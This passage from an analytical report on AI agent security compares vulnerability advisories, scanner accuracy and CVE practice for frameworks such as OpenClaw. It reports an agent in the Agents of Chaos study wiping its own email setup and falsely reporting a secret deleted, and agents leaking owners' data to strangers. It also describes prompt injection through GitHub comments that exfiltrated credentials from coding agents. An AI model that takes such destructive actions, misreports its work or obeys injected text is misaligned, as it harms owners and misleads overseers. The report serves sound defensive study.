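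PraisonAI's total is higher if its related packages are included. The project publishes its software under three names, which had 120 different advisories between them. Thirty-eight of these appeared on 18 June.

Public data roughly confirm Costa's figures for PraisonAI. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for PraisonAI in pypi* listed 67 advisories for the main package in late July, nine fewer than Costa counted, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Fifty-seven of them, or 85 percent, were rated high or critical, close to Costa's 87 percent. The advisories also came in bursts, with 52 of the 67 either about one month or about four months old at the time of the list.

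Costa checked whether PraisonAI alone had caused the increase in AI advisories. Without it, the monthly number still rose from 16 in January to 47 in June, spread over 20 projects, so the growth was fairly broad. But Open WebUI and the PraisonAI packages together account for 198 of the 347 AI advisories, or 57 percent.

OpenClaw is missing from the ranking because its developers distribute it through npm, the registry for JavaScript packages. The project had published 535 advisories by the end of April, more than all the AI advisories Costa counted. Costa also left out advisories that GitHub's staff had not reviewed.

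Popularity alone explains little of the ranking. PraisonAI has about 8,400 GitHub stars and roughly 14 advisories per thousand stars, while OpenClaw has about 388,000 stars and roughly 1.4 advisories per thousand. LangChain and its related packages are among the best-known software of this kind, but had only six advisories in Costa's data.

Code size may matter more, but Costa did not measure it. The titles of PraisonAI's advisories mention chat bots, a browser server, a job scheduler and a template registry, so researchers had plenty of code to search. Size has a clear effect within OpenClaw. Its channels had 119 advisories and its sandbox 39, but the channels consist of 15 adapters, which averaged about eight each. A fair comparison of projects would divide the number of advisories by the amount of code, or preferably by the amount of code a stranger can reach.

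PraisonAI's advisories are good evidence that its security was weak. Most are rated high or critical, and many concern servers that did not require a login. pypdf, a PDF library, had 26 advisories, none of them rated high or critical. Costa uses this contrast to argue that the number of advisories is a poor measure of danger. She also notes that all 120 PraisonAI advisories list a fixed version, which she takes as a sign of active maintenance. That is fair, although at least five titles on the Ecosyste.ms list describe incomplete or bypassed fixes for earlier flaws, and a sixth describes a flaw closely related to an earlier one.

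PraisonAI was not necessarily weaker than frameworks that nobody had searched as hard. Costa thinks the bursts came from a systematic audit, because the write-ups are detailed and several trace a flaw through the code in the same way. PraisonAI did have many flaws, but they were found because somebody chose to examine it. An equally careful audit of another framework might have changed the top of the ranking.

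The developers' policies also affect the comparison. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for open-webui in pypi* includes many cases where one user could access another's data, such as private notes. Open WebUI's developers treat these as flaws because their software is meant to keep users' data separate. OpenClaw's maintainers assume that users who share a gateway trust each other, so they would close many similar reports. If both projects used the same policy, the gap between OpenClaw and Open WebUI would probably be wider.

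Projects that attract researchers' attention also tend to keep it. About 50 of the Open WebUI advisories on that list date from after June, when Costa's data end. Now that huntr has closed its open-source programme, researchers have even less reason to switch from such projects to frameworks that few people have examined.

### What academics examine

Academics have concentrated on different parts of an agent. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025, selected from 743 search results. It divided an agent into four layers and counted how many papers dealt with each, though a paper could count towards more than one.

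| Layer | Examples of attacks | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | Prompt injection, jailbreaking | 56 | 66% |
| How it reasons and plans | Changing the agent's goals | 35 | 41% |
| How it exchanges information | False messages between agents | 24 | 28% |
| What the agent does | Misuse of tools, escape from a sandbox | 4 | 4.7% |

The last figure may be too low, because Hossain and colleagues cite nine different papers on the agent's actions in their own overview of attacks. That would be 10.6 percent of the total, and six times as many papers would still have dealt with what the model reads.

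OpenClaw's advisories have almost the opposite pattern. Only 2.3 percent concern the model's context, while the command policy, tool dispatch and the sandbox together account for 39 percent. The categories do not match exactly, because channels also bring in text that the model reads. But the channel flaws mostly concern who may send a message, which prompt injection papers normally take for granted.

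Hossain and colleagues attribute the imbalance largely to convenience. Researchers can test prompt injection or jailbreaking with only online access to a model, but they need a complete working agent with realistic tools to study sandbox escapes. Collections of test cases for prompt injection also appeared earlier, which made it easier to compare new results with old ones. The few papers on an agent's actions scored lower on reproducibility, averaging 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for papers on what the model reads.

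The balance may have changed since 2025. Lv and colleagues confirmed their 44 flaws in running agents, and Suwansathit and colleagues studied code from a real framework. The review is too early to include either paper.

### What advisories and papers miss

Security advisories leave out much of what academics study. A researcher can publish how often a model obeys hidden instructions, even if a maintainer has nothing to repair. This is one reason only 41 of the 2,888 recorded flaws in Ma and colleagues' study needed a model.

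*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related software. GitHub's standard form has no field for whether a model was involved, so Shifat and colleagues, like Ma and colleagues, had to read the advisories to find out. Of the 100 they labelled by hand, 18 involved prompt injection. None involved misinformation or the leaking of a model's hidden instructions, but Shifat and colleagues think this may reflect what people report more than what goes wrong.

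Papers, in turn, leave out much of what the advisories cover. For example, the faulty caller check in OpenClaw's phone extension was dangerous, but the mistake is too familiar to justify a research paper by itself. OpenClaw's gateway, the component with the most advisories, doesn't fit neatly into any of the four layers that Hossain and colleagues use. They also scored each paper on four measures of quality, and applicability to real systems had the lowest average, at 2.9 out of 5.

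Security advisories and research papers both tend to miss flaws that are dangerous only in combination. Suwansathit and colleagues found that three OpenClaw flaws, each rated moderate or high, could together let an attacker go from a model's tool call to full control of the owner's computer. The maintainers had fixed each flaw separately, so someone reading the advisories would see three ordinary repairs. A paper about a single type of attack would probably cover only part of the path.

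Another likely gap is slow attacks, in which an attacker gradually influences an agent over weeks through messages that look harmless individually. Hossain and colleagues found that researchers had tested most defences within a single session and had done little work on longer periods. Slow attacks are also unlikely to produce an advisory, because no single message has to bypass a protection. They are more likely to appear in a threat model, as they did in the Cloud Security Alliance's.

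Both records probably miss frameworks that are too small to attract researchers. They probably also miss companies' private changes to popular frameworks, because outsiders cannot see them. Security companies scan thousands of extensions, but a scan of skill files does not examine the framework that loads them.

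## Whether marketing skews the findings

Security companies supply many of the findings about agent frameworks, and most of them sell something that alarming findings make more attractive. A company could mislead readers by reporting flaws that don't exist, but maintainers can catch this by trying to reproduce the flaws. A company that reports only real flaws could still mislead readers if they wrongly assumed those flaws were typical.

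Marketing could skew the findings in five ways. Companies might choose famous targets, favour certain types of flaw, exaggerate severity, test software under unusual settings, or announce a large count without revealing how much they examined. Checking the findings one at a time can reveal exaggerated severity, but not the other four distortions, which can arise even if every finding is true.

### Targets and types of flaw

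If marketing determined the choice of target, companies' findings would cluster in famous projects more than other researchers' findings do. Both companies' and academics' findings cluster there. For example, AISLE chose OpenClaw, and Lv and colleagues chose popular coding agents. Nobody seems to have sorted a large set of advisories by who found them, so there is no good way to tell whether companies' findings cluster more.

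If companies favoured the flaws that their own products detect, two companies examining the same software would report different problems. Scanners show a similar disagreement about skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills in OpenClaw's registry. VirusTotal combines the results of about 70 antivirus and reputation services. A second scanner looks for fixed patterns in code and text. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to judge what a skill would have an agent do. Only 468 skills (0.69 percent of the total) had flags from all three scanners, and 81.9 percent of the flagged skills had a flag from just one.

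ClawHub's own automated review rated 206 of the skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these and SkillSpector only 14, but SkillSpector had flagged about three quarters of the 25,504 skills that ClawHub rated suspicious. The review uses the scanners' results, so these figures don't measure the scanners' accuracy. They suggest that a report based on VirusTotal would mostly describe malware, while one based on SkillSpector would mostly describe skills with risky powers. Either report could be lopsided even if the company behind it left nothing out for marketing reasons.

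Koc and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the scanners' different purposes, not to faults in them. This conclusion is convenient, since four of the six authors work for NVIDIA and the other two for the OpenClaw Foundation. It may be right, but scanners that were often wrong would also disagree with each other.

The closest peer-reviewed evidence that companies select what they publish comes from research on hacking campaigns. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 by companies and 71 by independent research centres. They expected companies to neglect attacks on civil society, such as activists and journalists, because these groups can't afford expensive protection. Only 82 of the commercial reports (13 percent) discussed such attacks, and 22 made them the main subject.

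Nobody knows what share of attacks target civil society, so it is unclear whether 13 percent is a fair share. Reports on a single group of attackers are a better test. Companies published 57 reports on APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, and 42 of them did not mention civil society. Yet when the security company SecureWorks counted the targets of one APT28 campaign, 36 percent belonged to civil society. A company's report on a different group described only government and business targets, although its technical data included a web address containing "tibetnews".

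Maschmeyer and colleagues call this a failure of omission. Someone who relied on the reports would have thought that APT28 rarely attacked journalists or activists, even though the reports were not false. The study cannot prove that profit was the cause. The independent centres are also biased, because they concentrate on civil society. Deibert directs one of them, Citizen Lab, whose reports the study uses for comparison.

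The result applies only partly to agent frameworks. A researcher at one security company said that an attack had to be unique in some way to get into a public report, and companies that look for flaws probably apply a similar test. But reports on hacking campaigns often rely on evidence that only the company has, whereas anyone can search the parts of an open-source framework that a company skipped. An activist group that couldn't pay might get neither a report nor protection, but a fix to OpenClaw protects individual users as well as corporate customers. The people most like the neglected activists are users of small frameworks that no company has a reason to examine.

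### How to read a scan

Many of the most alarming figures come from automated scans of thousands of skills. One paper reporting such a scan, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives enough detail for readers to correct its result. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who studied AI-discovered bugs.) Most of the researchers work at universities, but one of the two lead authors works for the security company Quantstamp. They collected skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed 31,132 of them. Their tool, which combines fixed rules with language models, flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1 percent, as containing at least one vulnerability.

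To test the tool, two security researchers examined 200 skills by hand without seeing its results. They judged 63 of them vulnerable. The tool had flagged 52 of those 63 and missed 11, and it had also flagged eight skills that the researchers considered sound. These numbers give the two usual measures of a scanner:

- Precision is the share of flagged skills that really are vulnerable. Here it is 52 out of 60, or 86.7 percent.
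- Recall is the share of vulnerable skills that the scanner flagged. Here it is 52 out of 63, or 82.5 percent.

The headline figure includes false alarms and omits vulnerable skills that the tool missed. Multiplying the 8,126 flagged skills by the precision removes the false alarms and leaves about 7,043. Dividing that by the recall adds back the missed skills and gives about 8,532, or 27.4 percent of the total. The correction is small because the two errors nearly cancel out. In the sample, the tool flagged 60 skills when 63 were vulnerable.

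This calculation assumes that the 200 skills are typical of all 31,132, which isn't quite true. Each marketplace supplied half of the sample, but one supplied 64 percent of the full set. Liu and colleagues also give precision and recall figures adjusted for this, 84.5 and 83.8 percent, which lower the estimate to 26.3 percent.

The sample also had a larger share of vulnerable skills (31.5 percent) than the full set probably does. Precision falls as vulnerable skills become rarer, because false alarms on sound skills make up more of the scanner's results. An estimate can avoid this problem by using the rate of false alarms among sound skills, which was eight in 137. If that rate and the recall hold for the full set, about 26.4 percent of the skills are vulnerable.

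All these estimates are close to the published figure, though none is very exact. Liu and colleagues put the true share of dangerous skills between 23 and 30 percent. Their margins of error for precision and recall should be about nine percentage points, because precision is based on only 60 skills and recall on 63. They give about five points, which would be right if each measure were based on all 200 skills. The study also left out 7,353 skills whose files had been deleted. If marketplaces or users had removed some of those for being malicious, the original share of dangerous skills would have been higher.

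### Vulnerable and exploitable

The manual check determined whether skills met the study's broad definition of a vulnerability, which covers malicious code, careless code, and patterns that could enable harm even if nobody intended any. In a subset of 1,218 skills that Liu and colleagues sorted by purpose, the most common pattern was installing other software without specifying an exact version.

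Suppose a woman installs a skill for reading appointment letters, and it always fetches the newest version of some library. The skill would count as vulnerable, but an attacker could exploit this only by getting malicious code into the library, and she would be affected only if her laptop then fetched it. Flagging the skill is reasonable, since attackers do sometimes take over libraries, but it doesn't mean that anyone can attack her today.

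Some skills are also risky by design. The tool flagged 67.4 percent of security-testing skills, many of which need to do things that would be suspicious in a calendar skill. Without that category, the overall share of flagged skills falls from 26.1 to 24.8 percent.

For other software, the owner's settings can decide whether a weakness matters. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of Model Context Protocol servers reachable over the internet, points out that source code cannot show how a server is configured or whether its access controls work. A scan of the code may therefore count a weakness that the owner has blocked, or miss one that the owner has created.

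Confirmed malicious skills are much rarer than vulnerable ones. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) describes a search of 98,380 skills that produced 4,287 candidates. After checking how these behaved, the researchers confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 percent of the total. This is a minimum, because a malicious skill might not do anything harmful during a test. A news story that used 26.1 percent as the share of malicious skills would overstate it by a factor of more than 100, even if both studies were accurate.

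### Severity

If companies inflated severity, other people would often lower the companies' ratings. A little evidence suggests exaggeration. AISLE's own table gave almost no support to its claim about the severity of its findings, and OpenClaw's maintainers closed 87 percent of the reports marked critical, though they don't say how many of those reports came from companies. VulnCheck, a security company, scored one minor OpenClaw flaw higher than the government's analysts did, but scored what was probably the same flaw lower under its other CVE number.

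Skill scans also provide evidence, but it doesn't clearly point to marketing. Liu and colleagues write that 5.2 percent of skills had patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". In the later search, 4.4 percent of skills were candidates, but fewer than one in 25 of those proved malicious. The two studies used different collections and methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that patterns associated with malice usually appear in skills that aren't malicious. Liu and colleagues assigned a severity to each type of pattern in advance, so the rating could not reflect how a particular skill used the pattern.

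The marketplaces themselves issue even more warnings. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *Context Matters* that ClawHub's checks flagged 46.8 percent of its skills, compared with 23 percent at Skills.sh and 6 percent at SkillsDirectory. They then examined 2,887 pairs of a flagged skill and the software project it came from. The project still looked suspicious in only 15 pairs (0.52 percent) after they considered its documentation, code and history.

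That result is more reassuring about malice than about carelessness, because a skill can do exactly what its project's documentation describes and still handle passwords badly. A patient attacker could also write convincing documentation or take over a respectable project. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned projects that an attacker could have taken over, affecting 121 skills.

Marketing is a poor explanation for ClawHub's high figure, because a registry has little to gain from frightening its own users. Caution is a better explanation, since missing a malicious skill could do far more damage than flagging an honest author's skill. In one month, OpenClaw closed more than 700 moderation issues about ClawHub, and about 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the automated check had wrongly marked as suspicious.

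### Counts without a denominator

A count of security findings is hard to interpret unless the publisher also gives the number of items examined, the definition of a positive result and some measure of accuracy. Companies often provide less of this information than academics do, at least with the figures that other people repeat.

In an audit of 2,857 ClawHub skills, the security company Koi Research found that 341 (11.9 percent) were malicious. It later raised the count to 824 as the marketplace grew. Koc and colleagues repeat the second figure without giving the new number of skills, so a reader cannot tell whether the problem was getting worse. Another company, Gen, counted more than 18,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to attack over the internet. That number is worrying, but without the total number of installations it doesn't show how common such exposure is. Inkog offers its report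 in exchange for an email address, which gives the company a list of possible customers.

Academics at three universities produced one widely reported count that could be mistaken for another example of this. The security news site GBHackers covered it in October 2026 in Divya's *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (2026). The original study is *ToFu*, by Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026). They tested 273 open-source Model Context Protocol servers with 3,405 tools between them, and found flaws in 118 servers (43 percent) and 343 tools (10 percent). There are fewer flaws (253) than affected tools, presumably because several tools on a server can share the same faulty code.

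Ananto and colleagues used each tool's description to work out which inputs it should refuse, then tried such inputs automatically. If a tool was described as reading files only from one folder but opened a file elsewhere, they counted a flaw. They treat how an attacker would get a model to send such an input as a separate question. That is sensible for people who write tools, since a tool shouldn't rely on a model to send only safe inputs, but it means the 43 percent is not the share of servers that a stranger could break into.

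The news article gives the numbers of servers and tools tested, and Divya cautions that the study did not confirm that attackers could exploit every affected installation. Only the headline omits this context. The article ends by promoting a commercial threat intelligence service, so even findings from non-commercial academic research can become part of someone's marketing.

The next table compares the main scans. The percentages differ mostly because the scans use different definitions, given in the last column.

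| Source | Examined | Positive | Share | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 skills | 8,126 | 26.1% | Malicious, careless or risky content |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 skills | 157 | 0.16% | Confirmed malicious behaviour |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 skills | 25,504 | 37.8% | Rated suspicious by ClawHub's automated review |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 skills | 206 | 0.3% | Rated malicious by the same review |
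| Koi Research | 2,857 skills | 341 | 11.9% | Judged malicious by Koi |
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 servers | 118 | 43% | At least one tool accepted an input it should refuse |

The share of skills that Koi found to be malicious is about 40 times the share that ClawHub found in its own review. Both figures could be right, because Koi did its audit earlier and ClawHub may since have removed many of the skills Koi found.

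Accuracy also varies too much for readers to guess it. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes a scan of 10,121 Model Context Protocol servers. When the researchers checked a sample of 150 findings by hand, 124 were correct, a precision of about 83 percent. In *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a similar check of 294 findings from another scanner gave a precision of only 56 percent. Precision was 79 to 93 percent for flaws that the scanner could recognise from a simple pattern, but only 17 to 24 percent for flaws that depended on how a program later used data. Only one person did the checking. Doubtful cases counted as false alarms, so the true precision may be somewhat higher.

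A scanner like that would report many flaws of the second kind, most of them false positives. This category includes flaws that could let an attacker run commands, which attract the most press attention. A company that published the total without checking a sample might not realize that most of those findings were false.

### Agents of Chaos

A test is unrepresentative if it uses settings that ordinary users don't have. The best-documented dispute over this concerns a paper by academics and independent researchers, so it is also evidence on whether companies are the only ones who overstate their findings.

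For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts and connected them to the chat service Discord. For two weeks in February, 20 researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. One agent refused to give a researcher the Social Security number in its owner's email, but revealed it when he asked for the full email instead. Another gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who was not its owner. When a different researcher pressed the same agent to delete a message containing a secret, it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the mail provider's server. The paper also describes attacks that failed, including attempts to impersonate an owner.

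Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software. The agent had unrestricted shell access and no limits on its tools. Some agents also had administrator rights. People other than an agent's owner could send it messages.

In OpenClaw's reply, Steinberger objects that the researchers turned off the guardrails, used no sandboxing and then wrote as if users got this setup "out of the box". He adds that OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent. According to OpenClaw Report, an anonymous website, the maintainers also object that the study did not compare OpenClaw with similar products.

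The researchers partly accepted the criticism. The first version of the paper disclosed the settings but not that they were unusual. In a revised version, Shapira and colleagues write that the settings differed from the defaults and did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations. They describe the result as a "homebrewed" system for several agents and users. But the abstract still refers to "realistic deployment settings", which is hard to reconcile with that description.

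Steinberger's complaint about sandboxing is weaker than it sounds. The current defaults also leave the sandbox off and let commands run without approval, though the default for commands may have been stricter in February. Administrator rights were unusual, but the email leaks did not depend on them, because an agent that can read its owner's email can repeat it to anyone it can message.

His point about strangers is much stronger, because in all three incidents the person talking to the agent was not its owner. The woman with the dentist's appointment would not have this problem if nobody else could message her agent. She would have a related problem if the agent answered her email, since anyone can email her.

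Shapira and colleagues can reply that they wanted to show that certain failures were possible, not to measure how often agents fail. One example is enough to show that a failure is possible. They also didn't need to compare OpenClaw with other products, though they would have to if they claimed it was worse than its competitors. And people do put agents in group chats. Wired's *OpenClaw Agents Can Be Guilt-Tripped Into Self-Sabotage* notes that OpenClaw's guidelines describe this as insecure but that nothing in the software prevents it.

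The findings are true, but they don't represent agents that only their owners can message. How well they represent agents in general depends on how many owners let other people message theirs, which nobody has measured.

The headlines varied in how far they went beyond this. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* described one incident, and Wired's headline claimed only that agents "can be" manipulated. The study supports both claims, but not the general verdict in Tangermann's headline, *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster*. That article does mention the virtual machine and quote OpenClaw's rule about a single trusted operator. Northeastern University, where many of the researchers work, was less careful. Its article *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test* explains that the machines were separate from anyone's personal computer, but doesn't mention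 that the researchers had departed from OpenClaw's recommendations.

None of these researchers was selling a security product through the paper, but they and their university still benefited from attention. Academic researchers can overstate findings too, though one case can't show whether they do it more than companies.

### What companies contribute

Security companies pay for research that few others fund, such as AISLE's audit of OpenClaw and Check Point's work on LangGraph. The end of huntr's open-source bounties has left even fewer other sources of funding. If companies could not use their findings as advertising, they would most likely produce fewer of them, and the remaining findings might not be more balanced.

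Despite their criticism, Maschmeyer and colleagues describe public threat reports as a public good, because anyone can read them for free and one reader doesn't use them up for another. Economists expect private companies to supply too little of such goods and to distribute them unevenly. That is a reason to also fund independent research, as Maschmeyer and colleagues recommend, but not to ignore what companies publish.

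Maintainers can also check a flaw no matter who reports it. OpenClaw accepted all 15 of AISLE's findings, and the marketplaces removed all 157 skills that researchers had confirmed as malicious. A company that announces a flaw that doesn't exist in a well-known project risks being publicly corrected by people who know the code far better.

This protection works well for individual flaws but hardly at all for general claims, because no maintainer is responsible for checking whether a quarter of all skills are vulnerable or whether OpenClaw is a disaster. The people who make such claims have to supply the evidence themselves, which need not take much work. Liu and colleagues spent 15 to 30 minutes on each of the 200 skills they checked by hand, or about 50 to 100 hours per reviewer. A company with the resources to scan tens of thousands of skills can probably spare the staff time for a similar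 check.

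## Public records of agent flaws and fixes made without notice

Anyone can check a published flaw, but a developer can also fix a flaw without disclosing it. Outsiders then can't count the flaw or learn from it, and people running the old version have no particular reason to update.

Suppose a user installed OpenClaw in February and has not updated it since. A good advisory or CVE record lists the versions that contain a flaw and the first version without it. A scanner can use this information to identify the user's copy as affected and show which version to install, even if the user doesn't understand the flaw.

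Public records also help people who received the software as part of another product. In June, a CVE appeared for a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covering every version from 0.2.54 up to the fix in 2.1.163. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* shows that OpenShift Dev Spaces, a Red Hat product for software developers, shipped with version 2.1.138, and lists the fix as deferred. Customers can decide to stop using the agent in the meantime. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316*, people whose copies of Claude Code update automatically already had the fix, so the record mattered most to everyone else.

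### Why agent flaws are hard to record

A CVE record normally lists a product, a range of versions and a remedy, and any of these can be hard to supply for an agent.

Suppose text on a web page leads an agent to send a private file to a stranger. The framework gave the model the text, the model followed it, and a tool sent the file. If three organisations made these parts, each could reasonably expect another to fix the flaw and publish the record. According to minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the CVE system, a working group thought most such problems arise in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves. On that view, the application's developer should usually publish the record, whoever made the model. The group had drafted a playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should get CVEs, and the Board discussed the need to distinguish vulnerabilities from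 more general weaknesses.

Version numbers are a poor guide to an agent's safety. If a company retrains its model to resist manipulation better, every framework that uses the model becomes somewhat safer without a new version. An agent becomes less safe when its owner switches to a cheaper model that is easier to manipulate, and a scanner that checks version numbers will not detect the change. A hosted service may have no version number that its users can see.

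The remedy for a flaw may be a changed setting or a new warning in the documentation. Neither changes the program's files, so a scanner that reads only version numbers can't detect who has followed the advice. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, considered it unclear whether the CVE system was ready for AI flaws.

### Comment and Control

The security engineer Aonan Guan used the name Comment and Control for an attack in which an outsider posts text on GitHub that leads a project's AI agent to reveal the project's credentials. He first found the problem in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks proposed code changes for security flaws. He then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to confirm it in GitHub's Copilot Agent and Google's Gemini CLI Action, which handles routine coding tasks. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code,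 Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies confirmed the findings.

Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Anthropic asked whether the attack could expose more sensitive credentials, and Guan confirmed that it could. In November, Anthropic paid him $100 and raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 (critical). Guan's account, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026), quotes Anthropic's explanation that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

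GitHub initially closed the report about Copilot, saying that it could not reproduce the problem and that it was a known issue without significant risk. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had built filters to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid him in March 2026, while describing the flaw as a known limitation of Copilot's architecture.

| Tool | Source code | Bounty | What the company did |
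|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Public | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | Public | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the model's input |
| Copilot Agent | Not public; Guan reverse-engineered the distributed program | $500 | Said it was exploring ways to restrict access to credentials |

When Guan published his account on 15 April 2026, none of the companies had issued a CVE or an advisory for these flaws. The warning in Anthropic's documentation was the closest thing to a public notice.

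The lack of notice mattered less to some users than The Next Web's article implies. The sample setup in Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* runs the current code in the project's main branch, so anyone who copied it automatically received the change that blocked the command. Google's tool also runs the latest version of Gemini CLI by default. Users who had pinned a specific version, a good security practice that careful projects often follow to guard against malicious updates, were the most likely to miss a fix and had the greatest need for an advisory.

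Updating also doesn't help if an attacker has already stolen credentials. With an advisory, a project could have replaced its credentials and searched its logs for signs of the attack. Nobody has published a count of the projects at risk. Guan notes that, by default, GitHub withholds credentials from automated runs on changes proposed from an outsider's copy of a project, which probably protected many users of Anthropic's tool. The Next Web writes of flaws "already being exploited in the wild" but gives no example involving these tools.

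OpenClaw's maintainers would probably have closed a report like the one to Anthropic, because the tool came with no promise of protection against such attacks. They would have had to accept one like the Copilot report, because Guan got past three protections that GitHub had built around the model. By OpenClaw's standard, GitHub had the weakest excuse for publishing nothing about a flaw it had confirmed.

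### Two CVEs in June

Two later findings in Anthropic's and Google's tools did receive CVEs. The first, CVE-2026-54316, is the Claude Code flaw in Red Hat's product. Claude Code let the agent contact any page on a large, pre-approved website without asking the user. An attacker who had already manipulated the model could use this to leak private data. The official entry, the CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), dates from 23 June, ten days after Anthropic's advisory.

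The second, CVE-2026-12537, affects Gemini CLI and the GitHub tool built on it. A malicious settings file could run an attacker's code on the host machine before the sandbox started. Google published the official entry, the CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), on 24 June with the maximum score of 10. The flaw had apparently been public for two months by then. Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting @google/gemini-cli package* (2026) gives 24 April as the disclosure date of a matching flaw and lists no CVE.

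Neither CVE covers Comment and Control. In both cases, the developer could point to faulty code, such as an overly broad list of approved websites, and the Gemini CLI flaw did not depend on the model. This may explain why these flaws got CVEs and Guan's did not.

Severity is a poor explanation for the missing CVE, since Anthropic rated Guan's finding 9.4 and the later Claude Code flaw scored only 6.0. Anthropic also had a way to get one. GitHub assigned the CVE for the Claude Code flaw, and The Next Web mentions three CVEs in another Anthropic program. Anthropic became a CVE numbering authority itself on 28 July, according to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026).

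Google's remedy for the Gemini CLI flaw, according to the CVE record, is to install the latest version and follow a guide to safe configuration. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208*, which reproduces Google's advisory, also advises users who pinned a specific version to upgrade and check their settings. Google could have published a similar notice for Comment and Control.

### VulnCheck and OpenClaw

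OpenClaw's security page listed 255 advisories on 10 March, according to Gooding. A copy of Jerry Gamblin's *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026) from the next day lists 81 CVEs. If each CVE matches a different advisory, 174 of the advisories (68 percent) had no CVE.

MITRE had refused VulnCheck's request to handle 170 advisories together, but VulnCheck could still assign CVEs one at a time. Of the 81 CVEs in the tracker, 46 appeared on 5 March. VulnCheck assigned the two for the flaw in checking a secret token. It probably assigned most of the other 44 too, since their numbers fall in the same few ranges and most of their titles follow the same pattern.

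VulnCheck continued this work after the argument with MITRE. GCVE's *CVE-2026-53833* (2026) concerns OpenClaw's adapter for the Chinese chat service QQ, which let some senders change a setting the administrator had not meant them to control. Version 2026.4.29 fixed the flaw, which became public on 28 May, and VulnCheck published the CVE on 12 June. OpenClaw numbers its versions by date, so the fix was probably available about four weeks before any public notice and six weeks before the CVE. Even a project that publishes a great deal can leave users of old versions unaware of a flaw for weeks.

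VulnCheck's work benefited users of CVE-based scanners. It also benefited VulnCheck, which told the other numbering authorities that its clients were interested in these flaws. But an outside company may know less about the software than its maintainers. GCVE's page shows 7,824 records from VulnCheck in 180 days, or about 43 a day across all products, which leaves little time to study each one. VulnCheck rated the QQ flaw 7.7 (high), while the National Vulnerability Database rated it 6.5 (medium).

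### Why the counts differ

Advisories without CVEs account for most of the gap between OpenClaw's two totals, but a CVE count can also differ from the number of flaws for other reasons:

- Two CVEs can describe the same flaw, as they probably do for the secret token.
- One CVE can cover two problems. CVE-2026-27004 concerns both the visibility of other conversations and a secret used by the Telegram adapter.
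- Records may use an old name. CVE-2026-24763 lists the product as "clawdbot", so a search by product for "openclaw" could miss it.
- Summaries can be wrong. The heading above the tracker's table of 81 CVEs gives the number as 11.

Some totals combine CVEs and GitHub advisories. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws it has found in other people's software. On 2 November, the dashboard showed 733 CVEs and GitHub advisories but only 629 findings that maintainers had patched. One flaw can have both a CVE and an advisory, so 733 is not a count of distinct flaws.

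A CVE may also describe a flaw that most users don't have. CVE-2026-26323, which has a high severity score of 8.6, is in a script that OpenClaw's contributors use to update a list of their names. The script isn't part of the program that people normally install, but a scanner that compares only version numbers could still warn ordinary users about it. A project exposed to Comment and Control would have received no warning.

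### Judging a project by its list

Suppose two projects each fix 100 flaws in a year, but one publishes all of them and the other publishes ten. A customer who compares them by counting advisories would prefer the second, although its users know less about the risks of running an old version. If enough customers choose this way, developers have a reason to fix flaws without notice, and later customers will have even less information.

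OpenClaw had published hundreds of advisories, many for minor faults. Anthropic, Google and GitHub had confirmed and paid for three flaws that could expose credentials, but none of the three appeared on any public list of advisories.

Many of OpenClaw's flaws are serious despite its openness. The tracker rates seven of the 81 CVEs critical and 43 high. Someone assessing the project would learn more from the repeated mistakes in its chat adapters, and from how quickly fixes reached users, than from the number of CVEs. A short list is encouraging only if the developer normally publishes the flaws it fixes. Minor flaws on the list are a modest sign that it does, because a developer that publishes only when outsiders force it to will probably leave them out.

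A very long list of advisories is also hard to use, because few owners will read hundreds of them to find the one that affects their settings. For most owners, the practical advice is always to install the latest version.

### Flaws that developers can only reduce

An update can fix a faulty list of approved websites, but it can only make prompt injection harder. Should a developer request a CVE for a particular case of prompt injection that they can't fully fix?

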